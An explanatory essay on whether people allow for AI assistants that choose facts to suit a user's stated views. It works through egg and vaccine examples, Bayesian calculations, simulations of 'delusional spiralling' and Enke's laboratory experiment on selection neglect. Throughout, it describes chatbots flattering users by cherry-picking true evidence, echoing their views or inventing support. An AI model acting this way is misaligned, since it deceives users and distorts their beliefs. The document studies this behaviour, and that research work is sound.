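# Do people discount information filtered by an AI that knows their views?

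## Information chosen to suit the person who receives it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often have some indication of what a user already thinks. They can fit an answer to that view by choosing which facts to mention, without stating anything false. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study whether people allow for this kind of filtering when they decide what to believe. Newspapers, salespeople and friends also filter information, but an assistant can do it afresh for each person and each question.

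Suppose a user tells an assistant that they suspect eggs raise the risk of cancer, asks for the evidence, and gets three studies. The studies are real, the assistant reports them accurately, and all three found more cancer among people who ate more eggs. To judge how much more worried to be, the user needs information that the three studies do not contain: how many other studies there are, what they found, how the assistant selected these three, and whether the three are separate pieces of research or papers about the same group of patients. It would help most to know which studies the assistant would have given if the user had said that eggs seem healthy.

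An assistant would have many studies about food to choose from. The review *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* took 50 common ingredients from random cookbook recipes and found recent research on a link to cancer for 40 of them. Of 264 assessments from single studies, 103 concluded that the ingredient raised the risk and 88 that it lowered it, and three quarters of the risk estimates had weak statistical support or none. These counts pool all the ingredients, so they don't give the balance for eggs. They do suggest that an assistant could often find real studies to suit either a worried user or an unworried one.

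### Terms for evidence and selection

Each study in the egg case is a *signal*, a piece of evidence that bears on a question. A person's *prior* is their degree of belief before a signal arrives, and their *posterior* is their degree of belief afterwards. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance at breakfast and a 70 per cent chance after looking at the clouds has a prior of 30 per cent and a posterior of 70 per cent. To update, a person should multiply their odds on a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If wet streets are four times as probable after a rainy night as after a dry one, someone who thought a rainy night and a dry one equally likely should put the odds that it rained at four to one after seeing wet streets.

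A *selection rule* is the procedure that determines which signals a person sees. An estate agent who photographs only the sunny rooms is following one. The rule matters because the user's evidence is the event "the assistant showed me these three studies", so the likelihood ratio has to be for that event. Three alarming egg studies are good evidence that eggs are harmful if they were drawn at random from the literature, but very weak evidence if the assistant would have found three like them whether or not eggs are harmful.

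*Tailored selection* means choosing which information to pass on based on how it compares with what the recipient already believes, as when a friend hears that you loved a film and forwards only the good reviews. The information doesn't have to confirm those beliefs. Enke (2020) points out in *What You See Is All There Is* that news outlets also favour events likely to shift their audience's beliefs, such as terror attacks, and never run a headline about a day without one.

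People can make two errors here that are easy to confuse. *Selection neglect* means treating the visible signals as if the source had left nothing out, or as if the missing signals looked like the visible ones. A traveller makes this error by judging a hotel from the photographs on its own website. *Correlation neglect* means treating signals that share a source as independent, and so counting the shared part more than once. An office worker makes this error when three colleagues tell her a rumour they all heard from the same manager, and she takes it as confirmed three times.

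We can call either of these an error only if we have a correct answer to compare it with. The *Bayesian benchmark* is the belief that follows from the evidence and the selection rule by the laws of probability. *Calibrated updating* is changing a belief exactly as much as the benchmark requires. A shopper who knows that a seller displays only five-star reviews can still learn that some buyers were pleased, and should think slightly better of the product.

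Enke measures the gap with a *neglect parameter*, written χ (the Greek letter chi). Apart from random error, the formula treats a stated belief as a weighted average:

stated belief = (1 − χ) × Bayesian benchmark + χ × belief under complete neglect

Suppose the egg user would report 40 per cent under the benchmark and 80 per cent if they took the three studies at face value. A user who reports 60 per cent then has a χ of 0.5, while one who reports 20 per cent has corrected too much and has a χ of −0.5.

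*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. For example, an assistant might praise a home cook's plan to triple the salt in a recipe. *Disclosure* is telling people something about how a source chose their information. It can range from a general warning to the exact selection rule. The word "sponsored" above a search result is a mild form of disclosure.

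### Choosing, repeating and inventing

An assistant can adapt to a user by choosing among true facts. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A user says that vaccines seem dangerous. Two true headlines are available, one about a new study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and one about a child who had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A "factual" sycophant, the paper's name for one that can only report truths, picks the allergic reaction because it does most to raise the user's confidence in the view they just expressed. If the user had said that vaccines seem safe, it would have picked the autism study. This exploits selection neglect, and checking the headline doesn't protect the user because the headline is true.

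An assistant can also repeat the user's own view in different words. Suppose the user in the egg example mentions having read that eggs cause inflammation, and the assistant replies that dietary inflammation is a recognised concern and that eggs may contribute to it. The reply sounds more expert than the user's remark, but if it is based only on that remark, it adds no new information. A user who treats it as a second opinion commits correlation neglect by counting their own view twice. This could be hard to notice when the assistant draws on something the user said weeks earlier and has since forgotten.

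A sycophant that is free to lie can also invent support. In the vaccine example, it could claim that the new study did find a link with autism. A user who avoids both kinds of neglect, by thinking carefully about missing headlines and shared sources, might still believe this, because the mistake is trusting the report to be accurate. Looking up the study does help in this case.

Some of the theory draws a less sharp line between choosing information and inventing it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) contrast sycophancy with hallucination, which produces falsehoods. They describe sycophancy as biased sampling, in which the chatbot draws examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were right, when it should draw them from the world as it is. Examples drawn this way may be true or false. In the version of their experiment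 with a deliberately confirming chatbot, however, every example had to fit both the user's guess and the truth, so the chatbot was choosing information rather than inventing it.

Actual replies mix these forms, and researchers divide them up in other ways. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish *agreement sycophancy* (excessive affirmation or flattery) from *perspective sycophancy* (excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint). A news summary written from a conservative or liberal angle can show perspective sycophancy without endorsing anything. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) include the omission of relevant concerns among the forms they list. A test that looks only for explicit agreement would miss such omissions.

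### What it means to discount

People who say that users "discount" a sycophantic assistant may mean that users suspect it of slanting its answers, that they rate it as less trustworthy, or that they change their beliefs less than they would if an impartial source had told them the same thing. Only the last meaning concerns what users end up believing.

A study can easily find that people distrust an assistant and rate it poorly but change their beliefs just as much. This is partly because a question about bias, a trust scale and a before-and-after question about eggs measure different things, and many studies use only one or two of them. But there is also a real psychological gap between suspecting bias and correcting for it. To correct for it, users have to estimate what information is missing, which side it favors and how much it should count, and nothing in the conversation helps them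 do that. They may also come to distrust the assistant in general but still remember three egg studies, each of which holds up when checked. And they may become suspicious only after their beliefs have shifted.

Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chat transcripts show this pattern. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on anyway. We can't judge from two extreme cases how common the pattern is, but they are a reason not to assume that people who suspect sycophancy correct for it.

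Similarly, a small change in belief doesn't show that a person allowed for the AI's selection of information. The person may just be stubborn, or may not have read the answer.

More discounting is not always better. An assistant should agree with someone who suspects that undercooked kidney beans are harmful, because they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement for this reason, and their grading scheme treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. Chandra and colleagues note that someone who discounts everything a source provides stays at their prior and learns nothing, even from the parts that were true and useful. On Enke's scale, a user who over-discounts to −0.5 is as far from the benchmark as a half-neglectful user at 0.5.

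### How an assistant comes to know what a user thinks

The wording of a question often reveals what the person asking it believes. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts the neutral "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which assumes they are harmful. In medicine the hint can be subtler. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, classifies a patient's question as leading if it asks whether a particular drug will work for their condition rather than which drug would be best.

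The wording of a question can be a clue to the user's views, but it can also be an instruction about which evidence to find. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, use paired questions that ask whether scientific studies show that a treatment is good, or harmful, for a condition. A person who types the "harmful" version may believe the treatment is harmful, or may want one side of the case for an essay. The essay writer has in effect asked for one-sided evidence and can easily allow for that, whereas a worried patient may have made the same request without noticing.

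Earlier turns of a conversation can give an AI more evidence of a user's views. A complaint about egg farming ten messages ago is relevant even if the current question is neutral. Jain and colleagues studied this with real conversations. They had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, had models infer each person's political views from the chat record, and asked the participants how accurate the inferences were.

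Stored memory lets an assistant use what a person said in earlier conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT can use, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT once remembered most details only if users asked it to or gave a strong cue. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in 2026, describes a background process that builds a profile of the user from many conversations, without the user asking it to remember anything. Anthropic is more restrictive about sensitive subjects. According to its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for personal plans, but Claude does not store information about health, religious beliefs or politics unless the user opts in. This keeps some opinions out of long-term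 memory, though the current conversation can still reveal them.

Memory also creates a risk that a mistaken belief the user once voiced will affect answers long afterwards. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests for this with synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to a model with memory.

A user's view can affect an answer before the assistant starts writing it. OpenAI notes that memory may shape ChatGPT's web searches, with the harmless example of using dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) therefore looks separately at which documents a search retrieves, which ones the model opens, and how it uses them. Users can see little of this. ChatGPT may list the memories and files that contributed to a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The list also would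 not tell the egg user which studies the assistant passed over.

### What each kind of study can show

Mathematical models show what a user ought to believe under a given rule for selecting information, and whether even a perfect reasoner could be misled. They are not evidence of what people actually do.

Laboratory experiments can measure that, because the experimenter controls the rule and can calculate the benchmark exactly. In Enke's design, a computer draws six numbers, and the participant sees one and guesses whether the average of all six is above or below 100. A program then shows further numbers according to a rule that depends on the guess. Participants must correctly answer questions about the rule before they start, which separates knowing how the source selects from correcting for it. Other experiments repeat signals instead of omitting them, which tests for correlation neglect.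 However, participants in such controlled experiments don't have strong feelings about things like the average of six numbers. Studies of markets involve decisions people care about more, but the researcher usually has to infer what buyers knew about the selection.

Audits of assistants vary the user's apparent view, hold the question or the documents fixed, and record how the answer changes. A careful audit also has to separate tailoring from the ordinary variation between runs of a model, so Yun and colleagues compare the answers to their opposed questions with a baseline in which the model answers the same question twice. These audits can measure how much tailoring there is for users to discount, but they don't measure human belief and so can't show whether users discount it.

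Experiments that put people in conversation with agreeable chatbots come closest to the egg case, and can measure suspicion, trust and belief together. But on most real topics, nobody can calculate how much a conversation should have changed someone's beliefs, so a rise in confidence is not necessarily an error. Batista and Griffiths partly solve this problem with a game in which participants try to discover the hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Because the researchers know the rule, they can at least tell when a participant has grown more confident of a wrong answer.

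To test remedies, researchers give people a warning, an explanation of how the information was selected, or the evidence that was left out, and then measure what changes. They need to measure belief as well as trust. They also need to include cases in which the assistant was right to agree, because otherwise a warning that made people doubt everything would look like a success.

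## What an ideal reasoner would conclude

An ideal reasoner would treat the assistant's choice of studies as part of the evidence. They would estimate how likely the assistant, given its selection rule, would be to show these studies if the claim were true and if it were false.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, illustrates how much the rule can matter. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides money. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers the contestant door 3 instead. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and rationality, points out in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that the right decision depends on how the host decides what to open, even though the contestant sees the same thing in each case. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch. The host had to open door 2 if the money is behind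 door 3, but would have opened it only half the time if the money is behind door 1 (choosing at random between two empty doors), so door 3 is twice as likely to hide the money. If the host opens door 2 every week regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, the contestant should stay with door 1.

Yudkowsky also imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates the probability that the coin favours heads. If the reporter chose those three flips beforehand, they count as ordinary observations, and the probability is 89 per cent. If the reporter mentions every head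 and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6 per cent. Someone who wrongly trusts a reporter to be impartial can therefore reach a badly mistaken conclusion from true reports. Even a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a reporter who mentions only those can make it look biased towards tails.

### Three studies out of ten

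Suppose there are ten studies on whether eggs raise the risk of cancer. Each study independently supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The user initially gives the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The assistant has all ten studies and knows that the user suspects eggs. It shows the user three supporting studies, or all the supporting studies if there are fewer than three.

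At face value, each supporting study multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Three of them multiply the odds by (7/3)³, about 12.7, and take the user from 50 to 93 per cent. That would be correct if the assistant had picked three studies at random. But this assistant shows three supporting studies in every case where at least three of the ten support the claim, so the user needs the probability of that:

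P(at least 3 of 10 support | claim true) ≈ 0.998

P(at least 3 of 10 support | claim false) ≈ 0.617

The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which takes the user from 50 to 62 per cent. The user has learned only that the literature contains at least three supporting studies, and a literature of ten would contain that many more often than not even if eggs were harmless. With thirty studies to choose from, the ratio drops to 1.002 and the user should barely change their estimate. For a heavily studied food, three real and accurately reported studies from an assistant like this may provide almost no evidence.

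Now suppose the assistant returns only two supporting studies. Under this selection rule, the other eight must have failed to support the claim. Two of those eight cancel the two supporting studies, and the remaining six multiply the odds by (3/7)⁶, or about 1/161. The user's belief should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent, whereas taking the two studies at face value would raise it to 84 per cent.

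This inference depends on the assumption that the assistant searched thoroughly. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a weak argument may mean either that no good one exists or that the speaker failed to find it. If the assistant has a one-half chance of missing each study, a user shown two supporting studies should lower their confidence only to 39 per cent.

| How the assistant chooses | Supporting studies shown | Odds multiply by | Belief, starting from 50% |
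|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 3 | 12.7 | 93% |
| Up to three supporting, from 10 | 3 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Up to three supporting, from 30 | 3 | 1.002 | 50% |
| Up to three supporting, from 10 | 2 | 1/161 | 0.6% |
| Same, but it overlooks half of the 10 | 2 | 0.64 | 39% |

In a reply to that reader, Yudkowsky says that belief should rise with each point a one-sided arguer makes, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more, and then drop sharply when the arguer stops. In the egg example, a user who gets the studies one at a time should be at 51 per cent after one and 54 per cent after two. A third study should take them to 62 per cent, but if the assistant says instead that it has no more, they should fall from 54 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Most people would probably feel at that moment that they had two studies in favour of the claim and none against.

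Real users don't know how the assistant chooses studies, but an ideal reasoner can account for that uncertainty. Suppose the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to pick studies at random or to pick only those that support the claim. If it shows three studies and all three support the claim, which would be unusual for a random pick, the user should be 81 per cent sure that the assistant picks supporting studies. Their belief in the claim should rise to 68 per cent, which is not far above what it should be if they knew the assistant picked only supporting studies.

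None of these results would justify ignoring the assistant. A user who stays at 50 per cent because the assistant always agrees has corrected too much, since the benchmark is 62 per cent and their χ is about −0.4. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing whatever evidence one dislikes on the grounds that someone filtered it. People who are annoyed by a contrary argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more evidence in their favour. Yudkowsky thinks strong suspicion is warranted only when someone is new to a question and has heard only one side of it, which is often true of a person asking an assistant about eggs.

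### Examples made to fit the hypothesis

Because the assistant in the ten-studies example can show only what researchers found, a reader can learn something from what it leaves out. Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that has no such limit and produces the examples one would expect if the user were right.

A user has some initial data, d₀, and gives each of several hypotheses, h, a probability p(h|d₀). They then pick one hypothesis, h*, at random in proportion to those probabilities and tell the chatbot what it is. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example, d₁, from the world. Over many such examples, the user would come to favour the hypothesis that best predicts the world, and would approach certainty in it if it were exactly right.

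The sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from p(d|h*) instead, meaning the distribution of examples that h* predicts. The user mistakes d₁ for an example from the world and updates in the usual way:

p(h|d₀,d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′. It is the probability that the user would have given to seeing d₁ before it arrived. Batista and Griffiths then ask what happens on average to a large group of users who start with the same beliefs:

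1. A user states h* with probability p(h*|d₀), and then receives d₁ with probability p(d₁|h*).
2. Adding up over every hypothesis that users might state, the share of users who receive d₁ is Σ p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀).
3. This is the same sum as the denominator of the updating formula, with h* written in place of h′, so the two cancel.
4. What remains is p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀), added up over all possible examples d₁. The probabilities of all the examples under h sum to 1, which leaves p(h|d₀), the belief that the users started with.

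So the average belief across the group stays the same however many examples the chatbot provides, although individual beliefs change. Suppose the two hypotheses are that eggs are harmful and that they are harmless, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 as before, and users start with a 50 per cent belief in harm. Half of them tell the chatbot that eggs are harmful. Of these, 70 per cent receive a study pointing to harm and go up to 70 per cent, while the other 30 per cent receive a contrary study and go down to 30 per cent, for an average of 58 per cent. The other half, who say that eggs are harmless, end up with an average of 42 per cent, so the average for everybody is still 50 per cent.

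If the users keep stating the same hypothesis, the gap keeps growing. Each user keeps receiving examples drawn from p(d|h*), so their belief concentrates on h* just as it would have concentrated on the truth with an unbiased chatbot. Eventually, without anyone having learned anything about eggs, half of the group is certain that eggs are harmful and the other half that they are harmless.

The result that the average stays fixed assumes that users draw a new hypothesis from their current beliefs in each round, while the result that confidence grows assumes that h* never changes. This difference matters little, because users who draw a new hypothesis each round also become certain of one hypothesis, though not always the one they mentioned first. Their chance of settling on any hypothesis equals the probability they gave it at the start.

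Batista and Griffiths stress that their user can go wrong without confirmation bias or wishful thinking, and their experiment with the 2, 4, 6 game tests the prediction on people. The user does, however, have to believe falsely that the examples come from the world. Someone who knew their actual source would see that p(d₁|h*) is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the correct response is not to update at all, although such complete discounting is an error in the ten-studies example.

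### A conversation simulated over a hundred rounds

Chandra and colleagues model a longer exchange, in which the user's next remark reflects what the chatbot has just led them to believe. The user is unsure which of two things is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts at even odds. In the simulations vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 per cent of the time.
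2. The chatbot privately receives two data points, like the day's two headlines. Each points to "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one data point. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report most raises the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
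4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, using their own model of how the chatbot chooses.

The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous. As a rough guide to realistic values of π, they cite an earlier estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading models in 2025.

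The basic user is naive and assumes the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot is free to invent reports, the share of naive users who spiral rises from nearly zero at π = 0 to one half at π = 1. At π = 1 the reports contain no information about vaccines, so the user is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth. The share is already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reproduced the pattern with 50 rounds, in which 44.5 per cent of naive users spiralled at π = 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at π = 1. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invents reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every positive value of π, because random errors don't build on one another the way agreement does.

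#### Limiting the chatbot to true reports

Preventing the chatbot from inventing anything lowers the rate for naive users, but the rate still climbs with π and is again significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. A hundred rounds of true data may not outweigh some cherry-picking, because selection changes how often users see support for their views. If a chatbot always selects (π = 1) and a user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true headline to support them unless both of the day's headlines point to "safe", which happens 36 per cent of the time. The user therefore sees support for their fear in 64 per cent of rounds, although only 40 per cent of headlines point that way. A user who says that vaccines are safe sees support in 84 per cent of rounds.

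These figures imply that a naive user whose belief in the truth has dropped below about 29 per cent will on average move further away from it. A user who starts at even odds will fall below that level after seeing three more misleading headlines than accurate ones. If the conversation went on without limit, about 15 per cent of naive users would at some point become 99 per cent confident in the falsehood, compared with 0.8 per cent with an impartial chatbot and the same headlines.

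#### Telling the user about sycophancy

The informed user knows how the chatbot works, including that it may be making things up, but doesn't know π. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learn about the vaccines and the chatbot at the same time. If the chatbot's replies keep matching whatever the user just said, the user infers that π is high and gives the replies less weight.

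Informed users spiral far less often than naive ones. PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, notes that the vertical axis on the charts for informed users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2 per cent of informed users spiralled at any value of π, although with 800 to 1,500 runs per setting, that is only a few simulated people. Chandra and colleagues had far more runs, enough to detect small differences, and found that the rate was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from about 0.6 upwards, where the agreement becomes so constant that users notice it.

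#### Doing both

When an informed user talks to a chatbot limited to true reports, the rate remains far below that for naive users, but it rises with π and is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The truthful chatbot misleads informed users more often than the inventing one does. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically. The figures above support this explanation. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40 per cent of the time, a chatbot that always selects true headlines 64 per cent of the time, and one that always invents 100 per cent of the time. A user needs many more rounds to tell 64 per cent from 40 than to tell 100 from 40.

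Another reason, which puts the result in a better light, is probably that informed users of a truthful chatbot keep changing their minds. A user who catches a chatbot inventing things stops listening, so they stay near 50 per cent and can't become 99 per cent sure of anything. True headlines are still informative, even when the user knows that the chatbot always selects them to suit the user's views. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous and gets a headline in support, they should multiply the odds of danger by 0.84/0.64, or 1.3, where a naive user would multiply by 1.5. If the chatbot gives them a headline pointing to safety, the odds of safety should rise by a factor of 2.25, because that happens only when it had nothing agreeable to report. These updates mostly move users towards the truth, but occasionally a run of bad luck takes them a long way in the other direction.

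### Whether ideal Bayesians really spiral

The large effects in Chandra and colleagues' simulations all occur in the naive user, who is ideal only in the sense of applying Bayes' rule without error. This user is certain that π is zero, and a hundred rounds of unbroken agreement cannot change their mind, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. The claim in the paper's title has still spread widely. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, cites the model as showing that sycophancy can cause delusional spiralling even in an ideally rational user. News coverage included The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

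For a user whose model of the chatbot is correct, the risk has a strict upper limit. The following derivation is not in the paper and needs only the rule for updating odds. After each reply, the user multiplies the odds on the false claim by

P(reply | claim true) / P(reply | claim false)

Since the claim is in fact false, and the user's model is right, each reply turns up with probability P(reply | claim false). The average multiplier is therefore

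Σ P(reply | claim false) × [P(reply | claim true) / P(reply | claim false)] = Σ P(reply | claim true) = 1

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Some replies raise the odds on the false claim and others lower them, but on average the odds after the next reply equal the odds now. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

Suppose many users start at even odds, 1 to 1, and each leaves the conversation on becoming 99 per cent confident in the false claim, which means odds of 99 to 1. Leaving a fair game early doesn't change the average, so the average odds across all users are still 1. The users who left have odds of at least 99, and nobody's odds can be below zero. If the share who left is s, then 99 × s can't exceed 1, so s is at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent. This limit is a case of Ville's inequality, and it holds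 however long the conversation lasts and whatever rule the chatbot follows, provided that the user knows the rule.

The informed user in the simulations doesn't know π, so they use probabilities averaged over all its possible values. The limit therefore applies to the average rate of spiralling over their prior on π. The rate at one value of π could be higher than the limit if it is lower at others. For example, if every real chatbot had a π between 0.5 and 0.7, a user who began by treating all values as equally likely could face an average risk of up to 5/99, or about 5 per cent. The limit is also proportional to the user's starting odds. Someone who is already 80 per cent confident in the false claim has starting odds of 4 to 1, so their chance of reaching 99 per cent is at most 4/99.

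Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's situation to Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy. In the standard example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor arranges an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge correctly believes that each flagged defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and so convicts all 60.

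The comparison is fair, but the prosecutor does so well because the judge starts out 30 per cent confident of guilt and convicts at 50 per cent. For judge and user alike, the chance of being pushed over a threshold on a false claim is at most their starting odds divided by the threshold odds. The limit is 3/7 for an innocent defendant and 1/99 for a user who starts undecided about vaccines and acts only at 99 per cent confidence. If that user would cancel a vaccination appointment at 75 per cent confidence, the limit rises to 1/3.

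Informed users can avoid delusion without learning the truth. Chandra and colleagues find that when π is high and the chatbot can invent things, these users' average belief stays near 50 per cent because they have found no source they can rely on. Konigsberg adds a second stage in which the user talks to a friend for ten rounds. At π = 0.8, the friend's belief in the truth is 9.8 percentage points lower if the user is naive, and 9.4 points lower if the user is informed, than it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg takes this to mean that informed users carry a subtle bias, which they pass on almost undiminished.

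Those figures can be read in a less alarming way. Konigsberg's measure doesn't distinguish naive users, half of them certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood, from informed users who all give the truth a 50 per cent probability, because the friends of both groups learn nothing on average. The martingale argument also implies that an informed user's belief in the truth, averaged over their prior on π, can't fall below where it started. Their friends mainly lose the knowledge that an impartial chatbot would have supplied. Consistent with this, Konigsberg detects no loss when the informed user's chatbot reports only true facts.

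Much of what Chandra and colleagues conclude still holds. Stopping chatbots from inventing things does not protect people who think they are impartial, and that result does not depend on the word "ideal". Informed users spiral somewhat more often at certain values of π than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is small, but add that a tenth of a percentage point across a billion users would be a million people.

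Their recommendation not to treat spiralling as a failure of vigilance has weaker support. In their own simulations, the highest rate of spiralling falls from about 50 per cent to under 1.5 per cent when a correct model of the chatbot replaces a false one, so the false model causes nearly all of the spiralling. They also argue that real people must be at least as vulnerable as the ideal reasoner. That is reasonable, but if the ideal reasoner's risk is around 1 per cent, it tells us very little about how vulnerable people are, which depends on whether they know that the chatbot selects what it tells them and whether they use that knowledge when they update their beliefs.

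## A laboratory test in which the source knows the reader's first guess

The naive user in those simulations goes wrong because they don't know that the chatbot selects what it tells them. Enke tested participants at the University of Bonn who had learned exactly how a computer program would use their first guess to choose what to show them. Of the experiments with a known correct answer, this one comes closest to a person getting true but filtered facts from an assistant that has heard their opinion.

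### Estimating an average from selected numbers

Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each one from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely, and could draw the same number more than once. Each participant first saw one of the six at random and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The instructions explained that the better choice was to guess "above" if the number they had seen was above 100 and "below" if it was below, and 93 per cent of first guesses followed this rule.

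The program then showed every remaining number of the six that was above 100 if the participant had guessed "above", or below 100 if the guess was "below". If there were fewer than three of these, it added random picks from the other side to reach three. The participant then estimated the average. A perfect estimate could earn €18, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of about 9.5.

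Before starting, participants had to answer questions about the rule, including which numbers the program was certain to show after a guess above 100. An experimenter watched the screens, helped people who got stuck, and excluded anyone who still didn't seem to understand.

In the second of the eight tasks, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and under the rule both had to be below 100. Each was therefore 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so the correct estimate was

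(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who ignores the missing numbers just averages the four on the screen:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110) / 4 = 130

The median estimate was 120, an error large enough to earn nothing.

A control group saw the same four numbers and also a 70 in place of each missing one. (In tasks where the missing numbers were high, they saw a 130.) They had the same information as the other group but didn't have to infer any of it from the program's behaviour. Their median estimate was 110, so people had no trouble with the averaging itself. Four of the tasks show the pattern:

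| First guess | Numbers on screen | Correct estimate | Ignoring missing numbers | Control median | Median with selection | Mean with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 150, 110, 150, 110 | 110 | 130 | 110 | 120 | 119.4 |
| Above | 150, 110, 130, 70 | 100 | 115 | 100 | 110 | 107.8 |
| Below | 50, 90, 50, 130 | 96.7 | 80 | 96.5 | 90 | 90.9 |
| Above | 110, 150, 90, 50 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 94.0 |

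Estimates were too high on average after a guess of "above" and too low after a guess of "below". But in three of the eight tasks, including the last one in the table, the median participant was exactly right and only the mean was off.

Neglect of this kind can lead people to different conclusions from the same facts. The missing numbers in the second task were 50 and 90. If a participant had seen the 50 first, they would have guessed "below", and the program would have shown them the 90 and two of the high numbers, say 110 and 150. The correct estimate from that screen is also 110, because the two missing numbers must now be high. But the four visible numbers average 100. Two people who ignored what was missing would therefore estimate 130 and 100 for the same six numbers.

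### How much people neglected

On the χ scale, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect, an estimate of 120 in the second task counts as 0.5. The 74 people who faced the selection rule averaged 0.49 across all tasks. Their χ was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than that of the 38 people in the control group, depending on how Enke handled extreme answers and which other factors the analysis included. Neglect also lowered people's expected earnings from their estimates, which were €6.33 under selection and €10.32 in the control group.

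Few people consistently made half of the necessary correction, even though the average χ was about 0.5. For each person, Enke found the value of χ that matched the most of their eight answers. Among 224 people in three groups that faced the selection rule, 60 per cent were best described as either exactly correct or completely neglectful. That share was 87 per cent among people whose type Enke counted as stable, meaning that at least three of their answers fitted it.

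Only 53 per cent of Enke's participants had a stable type, so the 87 per cent amounts to a little under half of everyone tested. The rest were inconsistent from task to task, and their errors didn't cancel out, because their average χ was 0.35. Other researchers have nonetheless taken the result to mean that selection neglect is all or nothing. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), a theoretical paper about people who learn from incomplete records, cites it as the reason for modelling a population as a mixture of people who neglect selection and people who don't.

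If AI users divide in a similar way, a selective answer about eggs would mislead some of them completely and others hardly at all, so a study that reported only the average change in belief would describe very few of them.

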